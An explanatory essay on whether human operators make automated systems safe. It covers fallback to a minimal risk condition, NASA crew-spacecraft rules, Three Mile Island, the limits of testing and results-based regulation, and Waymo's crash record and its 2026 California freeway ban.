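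*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), by University of Michigan professor Ben Green, surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms in government. It concludes that people can't do the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies legitimise flawed algorithms by promising it. An agency can buy a faulty system, assign an official to oversee it and consider the problem solved. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) adds that overseers fail partly because they have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

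Green would require agencies, before they adopt an algorithm, to justify using it at all, present evidence that the proposed oversight works, and win public approval. He writes about government decisions, but the same burden of proof would suit vehicles. A company that counts an operator as a safeguard would have to show that operators catch the relevant failures, or argue that its system is safe without operators.

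Defenders of human control can reply that both critics describe operators in name only. A named operator with the authority to refuse, and enough information to know when, preserves accountability and can handle cases the designers missed. Elish agrees that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, because machines can't be. But she notes that "human error" usually means the operator's error rather than the designer's. A law could just as well name the engineer or executive who approved the system.

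The argument about unforeseen cases is stronger, if the operator has time. A remote assistant can study a strange scene while the car stands still. The pilots of Flight 447 had four minutes and 20 seconds from when the sensors froze until the crash, with alarms sounding, and never worked out what was wrong.

### A machine that doesn't depend on an answer

An operator can be useful without being indispensable. The system can ask for help but move to a *minimal risk condition*, the safest stable state it can reach by itself, if it gets no valid answer in time. A valid answer comes from an authorised person, concerns the present situation and arrives before the deadline. The procedure has five steps:

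1. The system calculates the last moment at which it could begin the fallback and still finish before harm occurs.
2. It sends its request early enough for someone to answer before that moment.
3. It checks any answer it receives. Approval of a scene that has since changed doesn't count.
4. If it still has no valid answer at the last moment, it begins the fallback.
5. It stays in the minimal risk condition until an authorised person releases it.

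Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h is 150 metres from a junction where the traffic lights have failed. Gentle braking at 3 m/s² takes 32 metres, and the car covers another seven metres in the half second before the brakes take effect. It must begin the stop 39 metres before the junction, which gives an assistant eight seconds to answer. If the answer takes 20 seconds, the car waits at the junction and the passenger arrives a little later.

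Late answers can be handled by requiring the car to stop whenever an assistant doesn't respond within eight seconds. An inspector then doesn't need proof that assistants respond in time 999 times out of 1,000. Engineers can test the stop by leaving the assistant's chair empty, and they can repeat the test 3,000 times after every software update without running surprise tests on 3,000 people.

However, the fallback does not prevent wrong answers. Suppose that 1% of a million requests get no answer in time, and that the fallback fails in one of every 1,000 such cases, for a total of ten failures. If 0.5% of the other requests get wrong answers, there are almost 5,000 of those. The assistant in Austin did answer the car's question about the school bus, so the fallback would not have helped. A car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one may not ask at all. Anyone whose approval can set a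 machine in motion therefore still needs to be qualified.

NASA applies the same principle to astronauts, who are about as carefully selected and trained as operators can be. For crewed spacecraft, NASA's *HR-39* requires autonomous operation of any function whose loss would be catastrophic. Under the guidance, designers should consider that the crew may be absent or incapacitated, and the spacecraft must be able to reach a safe state without help from the crew or Earth. A fallback is compatible with the highest standards for operators, because even an excellent astronaut can lose consciousness.

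### When stopping is dangerous

A spacecraft can't make itself safe by switching everything off, because the functions that keep the crew alive must continue. Other systems have similar problems.

| System | Simplest fallback | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Car on a city street | Stop | It blocks an ambulance |
| Car on a motorway | Stop in its lane | Another vehicle hits it from behind |
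| Aircraft in flight | Keep flying and land | It needs fuel, working sensors and a runway |
| Surgical robot | Hold the instruments still | The patient is bleeding |
| Air-defence battery | Hold fire | The missile gets through |

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, maintenance workers accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut down automatically, as designed. Nuclear fuel still needs cooling after a shutdown because it continues to give off heat, but a relief valve jammed open and let water drain away. The operators had to infer the water level from another tank, which remained full, so they concluded that there was too much water and switched off emergency pumps that had started automatically. According to Elish, more than a third of the uranium core melted.

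She quotes a journalist who believed that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left the pumps alone. That is an argument for protecting a fallback from mistaken operators as well as absent ones. But if the automatic system had been using the wrong information instead, locking the operators out could have been just as dangerous.

An air-defence battery may have no safe state, because firing without an answer from the operator could destroy a friendly aircraft. Engineers can program it to fire or to hold fire, but someone with the authority to accept the consequences has to choose between them beforehand.

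### Relying on design and testing

If the machine must cope alone anyway, a regulator could drop the operator requirement and concentrate on what Firlej and Taeihagh call control by design. Software doesn't get bored or distracted. Engineers can repeat a test on every version and fix a fault across the whole fleet.

NASA's guidance shows how thorough such testing can be. It calls for independent reviewers to check the system and for simulations of normal and abnormal situations without human intervention, with the flight operations team taking part. The tests must exercise all the safety-critical code and show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

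But running every line of code doesn't show that the programmers thought of every situation. A car might correctly follow all its rules about traffic cones but have no rule for cones blown over by the wind. Firlej and Taeihagh add that nobody can exhaustively test software that keeps learning. They cite a 2013 US military roadmap that found existing test ranges adequate for systems with "very limited autonomous capabilities". Officials can also bypass some checks, for example through the Pentagon's waiver for urgent military need.

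Tests can also leave out how people and machines work together. Elish explains that an autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. By that standard, the autopilot on Flight 447 didn't malfunction, which left only the pilots to blame.

### Judging companies by results

A regulator could instead measure how much harm a company causes and let the company decide whether to employ one assistant per car or one per hundred cars. A company that caused too much harm would lose its permit. Injuries matter more to the public than staffing ratios, and nobody would have to define "active presence". Companies could also use cheaper methods that were equally safe.

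US vehicle policy has leaned towards this kind of flexibility since at least 2018, when Department of Transportation guidance favoured voluntary, performance-based standards. The planned rulemaking on performance tests for automated driving, RIN 2127-AM99, would be a middle course. A performance test specifies what a vehicle must do, such as stop for a pedestrian, and leaves the method to the manufacturer. It can reveal a problem before anyone gets hurt, but only in the situations it covers.

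Crash statistics cover every situation that occurs, but they take time to collect. On the streets where Waymo operates, human drivers have about 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles. By the 3/n rule, a company with no such crashes would need about 14 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. At a million miles a year, that would take 14 years, and the company would probably replace its software many times in that time.

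Regulators also lack the necessary data. Companies must report crashes but not miles driven, as *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains. The IIHS, the American road safety institute that published it, could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because no other company publishes its driverless mileage.

### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo began as Google's self-driving car project. Elish recounts that Google changed direction after deciding that it couldn't reasonably solve the problem of handing control back to a driver in difficult situations. The resulting cars have no driver on standby.

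Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had about 182 injury crashes, 82% fewer than the 1,023 that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The human figure includes an adjustment for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without it, the reduction would be about 74%. The independent IIHS study, which covered about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, found 81% fewer injury crashes.

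This is strong evidence that a car can have few injury crashes on city streets without continuous human control. It doesn't show that the car could do this without any human help, because remote assistants were answering requests and the figures don't isolate their contribution.

The comparison is also with all drivers, including those who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A qualified operator who is actively present should do better than that average. Waymo says it is hard to calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. These drivers would need to have less than a fifth as many injury crashes as the average driver to match Waymo. Streetsblog SF's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) objects that merely being safer than people is "an unlivable standard".

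On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Three of the cars had entered an active construction zone on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). The state DMV called the repeated entries into construction zones an "imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) had reported in July that Waymo was resuming freeway driving after pausing it in May over the same problem. After the ban, Waymo paused its freeway service in other states too.

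The ban is compatible with the 82% figure, because Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways. Waymo says the incidents caused no injuries or collisions, so a regulator who counted only injuries would have had no reason to act until a car hit a construction worker. Regulation by results therefore has to count dangerous events even when they cause no harm.

To resume commercial freeway rides, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. This requires better design and testing, not a remote driver in control of each car. Meanwhile, Waymo will continue freeway testing with trained specialists, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026).

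Waymo's record is of very little use for judging weapons. It covers millions of ordinary trips and harm that is easy to count, and it can be compared with the record of human drivers doing the same job on the same streets. Patriot's eleven or so engagements in Iraq are far too few for a reliable comparison. A weapon is also meant to cause harm, so counting casualties doesn't show whether it worked properly, and people may disagree for years about whether a target was legitimate.

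Doctors can count the outcomes of surgery, but a self-driving car's success on city streets is no evidence that a robot could perform surgery without a surgeon. The Chinese trial of remote surgery doesn't provide that evidence either, because surgeons controlled the robots.
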